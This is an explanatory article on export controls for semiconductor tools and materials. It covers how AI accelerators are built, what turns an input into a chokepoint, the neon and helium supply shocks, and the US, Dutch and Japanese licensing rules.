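# Export controls on chipmaking tools and materials, and their effect on AI chip production

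## How an AI accelerator is made and what goes into it

Export controls on chipmaking tools and materials are government restrictions on exporting the machines, minerals and chemicals that chip factories use. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan restrict exports of machines to China, mainly to hold back its production of advanced chips. Japan restricted exports of chemicals to South Korea in 2019, and China has restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, since 2023. In the dispute between the United States and China, the product that matters most is now the AI accelerator, a processor package built for training or running AI models. How much a restriction cuts the supply of accelerators depends first on where the restricted item is used in making them.

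In an accelerator, one or more logic dies do the computing, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them hold data and feed it to them quickly. Different companies make the dies and the memory in different factories, and a process called advanced packaging joins them. The four leading American designers of accelerators, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, own none of these factories. TSMC of Taiwan makes their logic dies and does the packaging, while SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply the memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four designers spent $52 billion on components in 2025, up from $22 billion the year before. Memory made up about two-thirds of the component cost by the end of 2025.

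### From blank wafer to finished layers

Production starts with a wafer, a thin polished disc of very pure silicon, 300 millimetres across for advanced chips. The wafer market is small for such a basic input, with worldwide sales of $11.4 billion in 2025, according to the industry's trade association, SEMI (2026). Five vendors took about 82% of revenue in 2023, according to MarketPublishers' *Global Silicon Wafer Market 2026*. The main producers are Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO of Japan, GlobalWafers of Taiwan, SK Siltron of South Korea and Siltronic of Germany.

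A chip factory, or fab, builds transistors and wiring on the wafer one layer at a time. This can take up to six months and hundreds of steps, according to ASML's *Strategic report*. Most of the steps belong to a cycle that the fab repeats for every layer. ASML, a Dutch company, is the largest maker of lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light.

The cycle begins with deposition, in which a tool coats the wafer with a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material, usually formed from gases. The main sellers of these tools are Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States, Tokyo Electron of Japan and ASM International of the Netherlands.

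Next, a coater/developer spreads photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid, over the film. Tokyo Electron sold 91% of these machines in 2025, according to Envalith's *Tokyo Electron Limited Full-Year Earnings Call Flash Report* (2026), which Tokyo Electron commissioned. The photoresist also comes mostly from Japan. *統合レポート 2026* (2026), the integrated report of the Japanese maker Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, puts the world market at $3.08 billion in 2025 and the company's share at 26.1%. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR and Shin-Etsu Chemical together hold about 90% of the market for the most advanced type, according to Digital Today's *Japan's materials grip strengthens in 2-nanometre era*. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo reformulates its photoresist for each customer and process, so a chipmaker needs months of testing before it can change supplier.

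The coated wafer goes into a lithography machine, or scanner, which uses light to project a shrunken image of a photomask onto the photoresist. A photomask is a plate that holds the design of one layer, and each new chip design needs its own set. Hoya of Japan is the leading supplier of the blank plates used to make the most advanced masks. After exposure, the wafer returns to the coater/developer, which bakes it and washes away part of the photoresist, leaving the pattern as a protective stencil.

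Etching then removes the film wherever the stencil leaves it bare. Most etching is "dry", meaning it uses reactive gases, in machines from Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials. Envalith puts Tokyo Electron's share of the dry etching market at 23% in 2025. For some layers, the fab also fires ions into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. It strips off the remaining photoresist, cleans the wafer with acids and ultrapure water and, for many layers, polishes the surface flat with an abrasive liquid called slurry.

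Throughout the cycle, inspection tools check each layer for defects and for alignment with the one below. Castellano (2026) notes in *Applied Materials Lost Share Across Key Semiconductor Equipment Markets in 2025* that KLA of the United States dominates this field. Deposition then begins again for the next layer.

Chipmakers and packaging companies spent $136.2 billion on chipmaking tools in 2025, according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*. ASML received $27.5 billion of that, about a fifth. The next largest suppliers were Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA, in that order. These five companies come from three countries.

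### Wavelength, process node and yield

The finest detail that a scanner can print follows from a formula that engineers call the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD (critical dimension) is the size of the smallest printable feature, and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA (numerical aperture) describes how widely the optics gather and focus the light, and k₁ covers everything else in the process that engineers can tune. To print smaller features, a fab therefore needs a shorter wavelength, a larger numerical aperture or a lower k₁.

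Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 248 or 193 nanometres. The best of them, immersion DUV machines, keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres. Glass absorbs this light, so they focus it with mirrors. Their standard numerical aperture is only 0.33, but the much shorter wavelength still lets them print finer features. With k₁ at 0.3 for both, the formula gives about 43 nanometres for immersion DUV and 12 for EUV.

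ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines, and it has about 83% of the overall lithography market, according to *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* (Tom's Hardware). Nikon and Canon of Japan supply most of the rest. In 2025 ASML shipped 48 EUV machines and 131 immersion DUV machines. A current EUV model costs roughly $180 million.

Fabs that own both EUV and DUV machines still use DUV for most layers and EUV for the most intricate ones. A fab without EUV can print features finer than a single DUV exposure allows by splitting a dense pattern across several rounds of exposure and etching, a technique called multiple patterning. According to Tom's Hardware, a 7-nanometre chip takes up to 34 patterning steps with DUV alone, compared with nine with EUV.

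"7-nanometre" here names a process node, a generation of manufacturing technology. The number once corresponded to a real dimension of the transistor, but nothing in a 3-nanometre chip now has to measure 3 nanometres. A smaller node fits more transistors in the same area and uses less energy for each operation. The American designers' accelerators use TSMC's nodes in the 3-to-5-nanometre range, according to Epoch AI. Immersion DUV can still produce 7-nanometre chips, but below that the cost and yield of multiple patterning become hard to sustain, according to TrendForce (2025), a Taiwanese market-research firm.

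Yield is the share of dies, memory stacks or packages that work. Every additional step can ruin more dies. If each patterning step ruined half a percent of the dies, about 96% would still work after nine steps and about 84% after 34.

A fab's output of accelerators depends on yield as much as on the number of wafers it processes. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* works back from finished chips to wafers using the size of the die, the number that fit on a wafer, and the yields of logic production and packaging. As an illustration, suppose 60 dies for a large accelerator fit on a wafer, 70% of them work, each accelerator needs two, and 95% of packages survive assembly. One wafer then gives 60 × 0.70 ÷ 2 × 0.95, or about 20 accelerators. If only 35% of the dies work, the same wafer gives about ten. Designers recover some of the loss by switching off the faulty part of a die and selling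 the die as a slower product.

### Memory and packaging

HBM starts as DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Memory makers run wafers through the same cycle of deposition, lithography and etching, but in their own fabs and with their own processes. They then stack the DRAM dies and connect them with vertical wires through the silicon. SK hynix held 50% of the HBM market in the second quarter of 2026 and Samsung 33%, according to Counterpoint Research figures in SamMobile (2026). Micron held almost all of the rest. Ordinary DRAM has one more sizeable producer, China's CXMT, whose share rose from 4% to 10% in the year to that quarter, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*.

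A saw cuts the finished logic wafer into dies. The usual way to join these with memory is TSMC's chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS) process. Logic dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that connects them with very dense, short wiring. The interposer rests on a package substrate, a small board that links the accelerator to the rest of the computer. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between logic and memory for a modern accelerator. Packaging also needs its own lithography and photoresist, though far coarser versions of both. The scanner for packaging that ASML first shipped in 2025 uses 365-nanometre light, a wavelength chipmakers used before DUV.

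This last stage is even more geographically concentrated than the earlier ones. TSMC now makes dies for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators in Arizona, but they all still go to Taiwan for packaging, and nobody makes HBM in the United States, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout chips built in America* reports.

Accelerators take very different shares of the world's supply of these inputs. Epoch AI estimates that the four American designers used only about 11% of leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, because phones, computers and networking equipment need them too. The same four designers took 80–85% of CoWoS capacity in late 2025 and nearly all HBM. A designer short of logic wafers can therefore outbid a phone company for them, while one short of memory or packaging generally has to wait for someone to build more capacity.

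Making an accelerator takes months even when nothing is scarce. Epoch AI assumes in its estimates that the logic enters production 12 weeks before the accelerator is sold, and the memory and packaging eight weeks before. Accelerators can therefore keep arriving for a while after the supply of an input stops.

### Machines, spare parts and consumables

Production depends on machines, spare parts, and consumables that the fab must keep buying. About 95% of the systems ASML sold over the past 30 years are still in use, so a country that loses access to new machines still has its existing ones. Servicing and upgrading installed machines accounted for €8.2 billion of ASML's €32.7 billion in sales in 2025.

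| Input | What it does | Leading suppliers | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon wafer | Base on which the fab builds the circuit | Shin-Etsu Chemical, SUMCO (Japan); GlobalWafers (Taiwan) | Consumable |
| Deposition tool | Lays down thin films | Applied Materials, Lam Research (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan); ASM International (Netherlands) | Machine |
| Coater/developer | Spreads, bakes and develops photoresist | Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Machine |
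| Photoresist | Takes the printed pattern and shields the film during etching | Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR, Shin-Etsu Chemical (Japan) | Consumable |
| EUV scanner | Prints the finest layers | ASML (Netherlands) | Machine |
| Immersion DUV scanner | Prints many other fine layers, or the finest ones by multiple patterning | ASML (Netherlands); Nikon (Japan) | Machine |
| Photomask blank | Plate that becomes the master pattern for one layer | Hoya, AGC (Japan) | Consumable, one set for each design |
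| Etch tool | Cuts the pattern into the film | Lam Research, Applied Materials (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Machine |
| Cleaning tool | Removes residue between steps | SCREEN, Tokyo Electron (Japan); Lam Research (US) | Machine |
| Process gases and acids | Deposit, etch and clean | Linde (UK); Air Liquide (France); Stella Chemifa (Japan) | Consumable |
| Polishing slurry | Flattens the wafer between layers | Entegris (US); Fujimi (Japan) | Consumable |
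| Measurement and inspection tool | Checks alignment and finds defects | KLA (US) | Machine |
| Optics, pumps, valves | Replace worn parts in installed machines | The toolmakers; Zeiss (Germany); Edwards (UK); VAT (Switzerland) | Spare part |
| Dicing saw and die bonder | Cut wafers into dies; stack and attach dies | Disco (Japan); Hanmi (South Korea); Besi (Netherlands) | Machine |
| High-bandwidth memory | Feeds data to the logic dies | SK hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | Consumable, as a bought-in part |
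| Package substrate | Connects the package to the circuit board | Ibiden (Japan); Unimicron (Taiwan) | Consumable, as a bought-in part |

### Licences and bans

An export licence is a government's permission for a named exporter to send a specified item to a named buyer, usually for a stated use and a limited period. Governments usually require one on the legal ground that the item is dual-use, with both civilian and military applications. Officials review the buyer and the intended use and may well approve the sale, though the wait and the uncertainty burden both sides. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse by default unless the applicant shows that its case deserves an exception. Under a ban, no licence is available. A government that refuses every application has in practice imposed a ban. ASML needs a Dutch licence to export either kind of advanced scanner, immersion DUV or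 EUV. Chinese chipmakers can still buy some immersion DUV machines, but no EUV machine has ever gone to China, and sales have been blocked since 2019 even though Chinese customers had already placed orders, according to Tom's Hardware.

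## What makes an input a chokepoint

Refusing an export licence reduces chip output only if the item is a chokepoint. An input is a chokepoint for a particular buyer when four conditions hold at once:

- A few suppliers make all or nearly all of it.
- A government, or several acting together, can order those suppliers to withhold it.
- The buyer has no quick substitute, whether another material, another supplier or a way of using much less.
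- The buyer's stocks run out before it can qualify a substitute, which means testing and approving it for production.

EUV scanners meet the first two conditions, because ASML is the only maker and needs a Dutch licence to export them. Silicon wafers also have few suppliers, but the five largest are spread over Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Germany, so no single government can withhold them. The condition about stocks applies to inputs that a fab uses up, and the equivalent for machines is how long the fab can manage with those it already has.

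### Import dependence, cost and bottlenecks

A country is import-dependent if it buys most of what it uses from abroad, but that alone does not give any seller power over it. China imports well over 85% of its helium, more than half of that from Qatar, according to Trivium China's *Beyond export controls*. But the United States, Russia and Algeria also produce helium, so a Chinese buyer that loses Qatar's supply can look for another seller, an option it does not have for EUV scanners.

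Cost is also a poor guide to whether an input is a chokepoint. Memory is the most expensive part of an American accelerator, while *What helium reveals about the next chip shortage* (Nguyen, 2026) estimates that helium costs roughly $10 per advanced wafer. Yet helium is as indispensable to a fab as memory is to an accelerator.

At a chokepoint, a government stops the sale of an input, even though the supplier may have plenty of spare capacity and a willing customer. A production bottleneck, by contrast, is the stage whose capacity limits total output, such as TSMC's advanced packaging, and investment in more capacity relieves it.

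### Why a cheap input can stop production

Many inputs to a wafer have to be there in fixed proportions. A fab cannot make up for missing photoresist with extra acid. Economists describe such a process with a Leontief production function, named after the economist Wassily Leontief:

Y = min(X₁/a₁, X₂/a₂, X₃/a₃, …)

Y is the number of wafers, each X is the quantity of one input that the fab has, and each a is the quantity of that input required to make one wafer. A fab with enough gas for 500 wafers and enough of everything else for 1,000 can make only 500. Prices do not appear in the formula, so the shortage would have the same effect even if the missing gas were worth a thousandth of the wafer.

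Most real cases are less rigid. The fab can recycle some gas or alter a recipe. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0.5, a 10% rise in the price of one input relative to the others leads firms to use about 5% less of it relative to the others. At σ = 0 the proportions are fixed. A standard formula then connects a shortage to output:

Y = [α × X^ρ + (1 − α)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

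Here X and Y are fractions of their normal levels, α is the input's share of costs, and the supply of all other inputs stays the same. Suppose an input accounts for 0.1% of costs and half of it disappears. The loss of output depends almost entirely on σ:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output lost when half the input disappears |
|---|---|
| 1 (the limiting case Y = X^α) | 0.07% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
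| 0.1 | 4.5% |
| 0.05 | 28% |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 50% |

A shortage can be a nuisance if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.1 and a disaster if it is zero, and nobody can measure σ that finely in advance. σ also depends on how long a fab has to adjust. A fab can do almost nothing about a missing gas within a week, but within a year it may have installed recycling equipment and approved another supplier. Forecasts of the same shortage can therefore differ widely if one looks at next month and another at next year.

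An input's low cost also helps the buyer, as long as the input is still for sale. If helium costs $10 per wafer and its price rises tenfold, the wafer costs $90 more to make. A chipmaker will pay that rather than let a production line stand idle.

### Tools, parts and consumables

A ban on new chipmaking tools stops a fab from adding capacity or, if it lacks the right machines, moving to finer process nodes. The fab can still maintain its existing output, because its machines last for years.

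A ban on spare parts and servicing gradually reduces a fab's output. In a hypothetical fab where 2% of the remaining machines broke down beyond repair each month, about 78% would still work after a year. Wafer output could fall by more than that, because every wafer has to pass through every type of machine, so the type that fails fastest limits the whole fab. It could also fall by less, since engineers can strip some machines to repair others or find parts elsewhere. Proposals to stop toolmakers from servicing machines already in China would have this effect.

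A ban on consumables does not reduce a fab's output at first, because the fab can draw on its stocks. When the stocks run out, output falls at once to whatever level the remaining supply allows. Japan's 2019 curbs on chemicals for South Korea and China's controls on gallium and germanium both cover materials that production uses up, so the size of stocks matters a great deal in judging them.

An example with invented numbers shows how stocks, supplier shares and qualification time combine. A fab holds I months of stock of a chemical, measured at its normal rate of use. It then loses a share s of its supply, and it needs Q months to qualify a substitute. Over those Q months the missing deliveries add up to s × Q months of normal use, and the stock makes up for I of them. So:

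Lost output = sQ − I, in months of normal production, when the result is positive

If I = 3, s = 0.6 and Q = 9, the fab falls short by 0.6 of a month's supply each month, so its three months of stock last five months. For the remaining four months, it can run at only 40% of its normal rate. It loses 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 months of production, which matches the formula (0.6 × 9 − 3 = 2.4).

The fab would lose nothing if it could qualify a substitute in five months or if it held 5.4 months of stock. The calculation assumes fixed proportions, steady deliveries from the remaining suppliers and no attempt to economise, so the result is close to a worst case for a given s and Q.

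A fab that has all the chemicals it needs but cannot buy the tools for a planned 20% expansion keeps its present output, but each month it falls short of its plan by a fifth of a month's present production. After a year the shortfall is 2.4 months' worth, the same as the loss at the fab without the chemical. The chemical shortage ends when the substitute arrives, while the shortfall from the missing tools keeps growing until the fab can get them, reaching 7.2 months' worth after three years.

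### Neon after Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 suddenly cut off a supply of neon, a consumable that DUV scanners need for the gas mixture in their lasers. At first, no export control was involved. Ukraine supplied much of the neon because its steelworks ran plants that separate air into its components, which yields neon as a by-product. The cost of building such a plant grows more slowly than its capacity, as R&D World explains, so Ukraine's very large plants produced cheap crude neon for local companies to purify.

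Estimates of Ukraine's share of neon supply vary by year and by the market measured. The US International Trade Commission (USITC) put it at about 70% of chipmakers' neon in 2014. For the period just before the invasion, SPIE, a professional society for optics, gives 50 to 70% of world production. Two purifying companies, Ingas and Cryoin, together made 45 to 54% of chip-grade neon, according to TechCentral's *Neon gas crisis threatens world's chip supplies* (2022). Both had stopped work by 11 March.

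After Russia occupied Crimea in 2014, neon prices reportedly rose by more than 600%, according to USITC. People outside the chip companies did not know how much neon those companies had in stock. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found press estimates ranging from one month's supply to twelve. PC Gamer's *Major chipmakers could weather neon shortages as result of war in Ukraine* gave a figure of two months or more for large chipmakers.

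In June 2022 Russia restricted exports of noble gases, including neon, in retaliation against sanctions. According to SiliconExpert's *Russia Bans Export of Neon Gas* (2022), Russia produced about 30% of the world's neon, and Russia and Ukraine together produced 80%.

With half the supply gone, two months of stock and, say, nine months to qualify a replacement, the formula predicts a loss of 2.5 months of production. No loss of that size occurred, and worldwide chip sales rose by about 3% in 2022. A year after the invasion, SPIE described a significant effect on the cost of these gases and on the complexity of supply chains. Sales are a rough measure of output, and weaker demand for chips in the second half of 2022 would have eased any shortage of neon. Still, the loss of a fifth of a year's production would have been very noticeable.

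So chipmakers either had larger neon stocks than the lower estimates, or took well under nine months to find new supplies and ways to use less. Ukraine's neon was easier to replace than expected from its market share, because air contains neon and Ukraine's advantage was the size of its plants. Other countries with large steelworks could capture neon too, at a higher price.

### Helium since March 2026

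Helium was a second, longer test. Chipmakers use it to draw heat away from wafers, and no affordable gas works as well. The physicist Moses Chan says in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) that neon might be 10,000 times more expensive. Most helium comes from processing natural gas, and Qatar supplied about 30% of the world's helium. Early in Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian attacks stopped gas production at Qatar's Ras Laffan complex. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out.

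Transport problems made the disruption worse. The helium trade relies on about 2,000 special containers, and many were stuck in Qatar or on ships. The helium consultant Phil Kornbluth told Scientific American that the disruption would have lasted at least two more months even if the strait had reopened the next day.

The main chipmaking countries in Asia looked badly exposed. TrendForce reported that South Korea bought 64.7% of its helium from Qatar in 2025. The figures for Taiwan conflict. TrendForce relayed an estimate of about 30%, while *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) found that Qatar supplied nearly 88% of Taiwan's imports of rare gases, which include helium. TSMC had a little over two months of stock, and Samsung and SK hynix said they could last for several months.

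Those stocks alone could not have made up for TSMC's lost supply through the year. Two months of stock would have lasted about 2.3 months, until mid-May, if TSMC had lost 88% of its supply, and until late September if it had lost only 30%. According to Marketplace, the Qatari supply was still missing in early November.

Yet chip production held up. Hutcheson (2026) reported no measurable effect on the industry's sales or production after ten weeks (*The Iran War's Helium disconnect update*). In late June, Petroni and Orru found plants around the world still running at their usual pace (*Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*). TSMC expected no significant impact, and the European chipmakers Infineon and STMicroelectronics reported none. SK hynix, the largest HBM maker, had a record operating margin of 72% in the first quarter, according to Oninvest's *Key supplier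 Nvidia quintuples profits despite war and raw material shortages*.

The evidence is less reassuring for smaller companies and for China. Marketplace reported that Polar Semiconductor, a Minnesota chipmaker, said one of its three helium suppliers had restricted deliveries, though a chemist Marketplace interviewed had heard of no plant closures. The Standard's *China temporarily bans helium exports as US Iran tensions flare again* (2026) reported that shortages earlier in the year had disrupted companies in many countries, including China.

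Large chipmakers got through the helium shortage mainly because they could outbid other users. An analyst at the rating agency Moody's told Petroni and Orru that chip companies buy about a quarter of the world's helium and have "almost no sensitivity to high helium prices". Suppose the world normally produces 100 units, of which chipmakers use 25 and everybody else uses 75. Without Qatar's 30 units, 70 remain. If chipmakers still buy their usual 25, all other users are left with 45, a cut of 40%.

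Suppliers also tend to serve chipmakers and hospitals first, according to Physics Today. Trivium China doubted that chipmakers would keep this priority in a severe shortage, when healthcare and the military might come before fabs. The large chipmakers did not face that situation in 2026.

The cost of this security was modest. Petroni and Orru reported that spot prices, which are for immediate delivery, more than doubled early in the war. The Japanese gas supplier Nippon Sanso announced increases of more than 30% from July (Chiang, 2026, *Nippon Sanso raises helium prices over 30%*). Hutcheson noted that GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker, expected helium to reduce its profit margin by about half a percentage point in each remaining quarter of 2026.

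Replacement gas also arrived, and by July Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were buying more of their helium and similar gases from the United States than from any other country, according to Wang (2026), in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*. American suppliers could deliver more than they were producing by drawing on underground storage caverns. Changing the source of a gas is also simpler than changing the source of a made-to-order photoresist, because helium is the same element whether it comes from Texas or Qatar, and the fab mainly has to check its purity.

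Finally, although helium has no good substitute, a fab can buy much less of it by recycling. TSMC recovers 80 to 90% of the helium it uses, according to Hutcheson. A fab that went from recycling none of its helium to recycling 80% would need only a fifth as much new gas per wafer.

Governments made the shortage somewhat worse. In April, Russia began requiring official approval for helium exports, a rule that runs until the end of 2027 (Interfax, *Russian govt brings in temporary authorization procedure for helium exports*, 2026). China temporarily banned helium exports in July, and its commerce ministry explained that the country is a major importer and wanted to secure its own supply (MOFCOM, 2026). Both governments were protecting users at home, and neither controlled enough of the market to stop chip production abroad. The US Energy Department still added helium to its list of critical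 materials in October, and one of its officials said that helium "could be a single point of failure" (St. John, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*, 2026).

Both wars shrank the world's supply of a gas, but any chipmaker could still bid for what remained. An export control aimed at one country leaves world supply the same, but the targeted buyer cannot get a licence by offering more money, so the wealth that protected chipmakers in 2026 helps it less. Its best hope is to buy through a third country, which is fairly easy with a gas that traders handle in bulk and much harder with a scanner that the manufacturer has to install.

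## Which chipmaking tools are controlled, and how US law reaches foreign makers

Chinese chipmakers buy most of their advanced tools from companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. If only US companies had to stop selling, Dutch and Japanese companies could take over many of the orders. The United States has therefore persuaded both allies to adopt their own controls and has extended US law to some tools made abroad.

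The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the main US rules in October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. The rules combine four kinds of control, and a single sale can fall under several of them.

| Kind of control | When the exporter needs a licence |
|---|---|
| By item | The tool is one of the listed advanced types and is going to China |
| By end use | The item, listed or not, is going to a Chinese fab that makes advanced chips |
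| By buyer | The customer is on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist |
| On US persons | An American helps an advanced Chinese fab, even with goods that US law does not otherwise cover |

### Tools on the list

The Commerce Department defines the listed tools by what they can do. An etching tool is on the list if it can remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times as fast as it removes silicon. Fabs need this to make the newest type of transistor, which they build by stacking thin layers of the two materials and then etching away the silicon-germanium to leave sheets of silicon. The October 2022 list also included deposition tools that can fill narrow gaps from the bottom up with cobalt or tungsten without leaving a void larger than 3 nanometres.

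Definitions this specific can easily be too narrow or too broad. The October 2022 list covered tools that deposit cobalt by electroplating but omitted electroless plating, a chemical process with the same result. After a commenter pointed out the omission, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) added electroless plating. Another commenter objected that the tungsten definition was too broad because it included tools that fabs use for older chips and can buy outside the United States.

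For lithography, the list uses the Rayleigh formula with k₁ fixed at 0.25. A scanner that uses 193-nanometre light is listed if the formula gives 45 nanometres or less. An immersion DUV machine with a numerical aperture of 1.35 is listed because its result is 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nanometres. A "dry" machine, which has no film of water and a numerical aperture of 0.93, comes out at about 52 nanometres and is not listed. EUV scanners are listed because they use light with a shorter wavelength.

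Controls on immersion machines also depend on overlay error, which is how far a pattern can land out of line with the layer beneath it when the same machine prints both. Multiple patterning needs low overlay error because its exposures have to line up. The strictest controls apply to machines with an error of 1.5 nanometres or less. In October 2023 the United States extended controls to older machines with errors of up to 2.4 nanometres, but only for some buyers.

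### Advanced fabs, blacklisted buyers and US persons

Most chipmaking tools are not on the list of advanced types. A US exporter still needs a licence to send one to China if it knows that the buyer will use it to make "advanced-node" chips. The same goes for parts and materials. Three kinds of chip count as advanced-node:

- logic chips made at a 16/14-nanometre node or smaller, or with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon;
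- NAND flash, the memory that keeps data when the power is off, with 128 or more layers;
- DRAM with a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres, or with more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre.

The definition of DRAM dates from December 2024. Before then, the test was a half-pitch (half the distance between neighbouring lines in the pattern) of 18 nanometres or less. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that memory makers could get around this by using more compact cells or by stacking dies, as in HBM. The new limit on cell size is close to the cell size implied by the old test. A cell in the usual DRAM layout takes up about six times the square of the half-pitch, and 6 × 18² is 1,944 square nanometres, or 0.0019 square micrometres.

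The Entity List names companies and specifies which goods exporters need a licence to send them. Huawei has been on it since 2019 and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, since 2020. In December 2024 the Commerce Department added 140 entries, mostly Chinese companies involved in making chips or chipmaking tools. Subsidiaries of listed companies do not automatically count as listed, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed the rule that would include them until January 2027.

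Under the control on US persons, US citizens, permanent residents and US companies need a licence to help an advanced Chinese fab, for instance by delivering or servicing a foreign-made tool. In October 2022 the control affected many Americans working for foreign toolmakers. A year later the Commerce Department relaxed it for Americans whose employers are headquartered in the United States or a close ally.

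### Following a foreign-made etching tool through the rules

Suppose a company based in Singapore builds an etching tool there and sells it to a chipmaker in Shanghai for $5 million. The tool removes silicon-germanium 150 times as fast as silicon, so it is a listed type. No American company takes part in the sale, but US law can still apply, either because the tool contains American parts or because it was made with American technology.

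Under the de minimis rule, a foreign product bound for China normally falls under US export law only if controlled US parts make up more than 25% of its value. If a $5 million etching tool contains $600,000 worth of such parts, their share is 12% and its maker needs no US licence.

Since December 2024, that 25% threshold has not applied to listed tools bound for China that contain a US-origin chip of a type on the US control list. One such chip in a tool's control unit can therefore bring the whole machine under US law, whatever the chip costs.

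The company might respond by replacing the American chip with a Taiwanese one. Commenters had warned in 2022 that unilateral controls would encourage foreign companies to "design out" American products in this way. But the tool could still fall under the foreign direct product rule for chipmaking tools, which applies as follows:

1. **The tool.** It must be of a listed type. The etching tool is.
2. **The link to US technology.** One of three links is enough. The maker used certain US technology or software to produce the tool; or it built the tool in a plant whose main equipment derives from such technology; or the tool contains a part, such as a chip, that came from a plant of that kind.
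3. **The destination.** The seller must know, or have reason to know, that the tool is going to China or another country under a US arms embargo.
4. **The exporter's location.** The seller needs no US licence if it exports from one of a group of allied countries, or from a country with equivalent controls. A company with a Chinese parent cannot use this exemption. Singapore is not in the allied group, so the seller needs a licence unless Singapore adopts equivalent controls.

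The rule is so broad because it can apply to a machine through a chip inside it. Almost every modern machine contains chips, and American tools are so common in the world's fabs that, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, exporters can presume any chip has passed through at least one. To escape the rule, the Singaporean company would have to find chips from a fab with no qualifying American equipment, which is far harder than avoiding American suppliers.

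If the tool removed silicon-germanium only 20 times as fast as silicon and met none of the other definitions, it would not be a listed type, so the Singaporean company could sell it to most Chinese chipmakers without a US licence. The exception is sales involving companies marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List, a label for companies that the Commerce Department connects with advanced chip production. A separate foreign direct product rule for these sales covers a much longer list of tools, including many ordinary ones. These sales also have no de minimis threshold if the tool contains a US-origin chip on the control list.

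Whether a sale needs a US licence also depends on the maker's nationality. If a Japanese company owned the plant in Singapore, it would need a licence to sell to a Footnote 5 buyer only for a small group of the more capable tools on that longer list. If it made the tool in Japan, it would generally need no US licence. The Commerce Department grants this exemption because the allied governments have the legal power to control these tools themselves. What ASML and Tokyo Electron, the most important toolmakers outside the United States, can sell to these buyers therefore depends mainly on Dutch and Japanese law.

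### The Dutch and Japanese controls

The Netherlands began requiring licences for advanced immersion DUV machines on 1 September 2023. The rule covered ASML's NXT:2000i and later models, which have overlay errors of 1.5 nanometres or less, along with some deposition tools. It did not cover two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which Chinese fabs could also use for multiple patterning.

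The United States controlled the older models through the de minimis rule. From November 2023, it set the threshold for US content at zero for machines bound for a fab making advanced logic chips, unless the exporting country controlled them itself. ASML could still ship the same machine to a fab making older chips without a US licence. In September 2024 the Netherlands put the older models on its own control list. ASML now applies for licences to the Dutch government instead, which can approve a machine for one Chinese customer and refuse it for another. In April 2025 the Netherlands added some measurement and inspection tools to its list.

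Japan's controls took effect on 23 July 2023 and cover 23 kinds of equipment: 11 for deposition, four for lithography, three each for etching and cleaning, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. Exports to most countries, including China, require an individual licence, though the rule does not name China. Exports to 42 friendly countries get simpler terms.

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
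|---|---|---|---|
| Listed tools | Advanced tools for most stages of production | EUV and immersion DUV scanners; some deposition, measurement and inspection tools | 23 kinds of equipment |
| Unlisted tools for advanced Chinese fabs | Licence required | No comparable general rule | No comparable general rule |
| Citizens working for foreign companies | Partly covered | No comparable rule | No comparable rule |

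The second row shows the most important difference. If a Chinese fab that makes 14-nanometre chips wants an ordinary cleaning tool that is on no country's control list, an American company needs a licence to sell it, while a Japanese company may be free to sell it without one. Commenters on the October 2022 rule raised the lack of matching controls in allied countries, and the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that national security was too urgent to wait for international agreement. In October 2025 the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that Dutch and Japanese toolmakers were still selling to Chinese companies that American toolmakers could not supply.

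Some members of Congress want to use the MATCH Act, a bill, to press allies to bring their controls into line with American ones. In November 2026 the EU warned the United States against coercive measures aimed at European makers of chipmaking tools (dpa-AFX, *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster*, 2026).

### Why one Chinese fab can buy a tool and another cannot

An exporter can usually ship an unlisted American deposition tool without a licence to a Chinese fab making 28-nanometre logic chips, if the buyer is not on the Entity List. The exporter needs a licence to send the same tool to a fab making 14-nanometre chips. The United States drew this distinction to hold back advanced production without disrupting the global supply of older chips, many of them made in China, that go into cars and household appliances.

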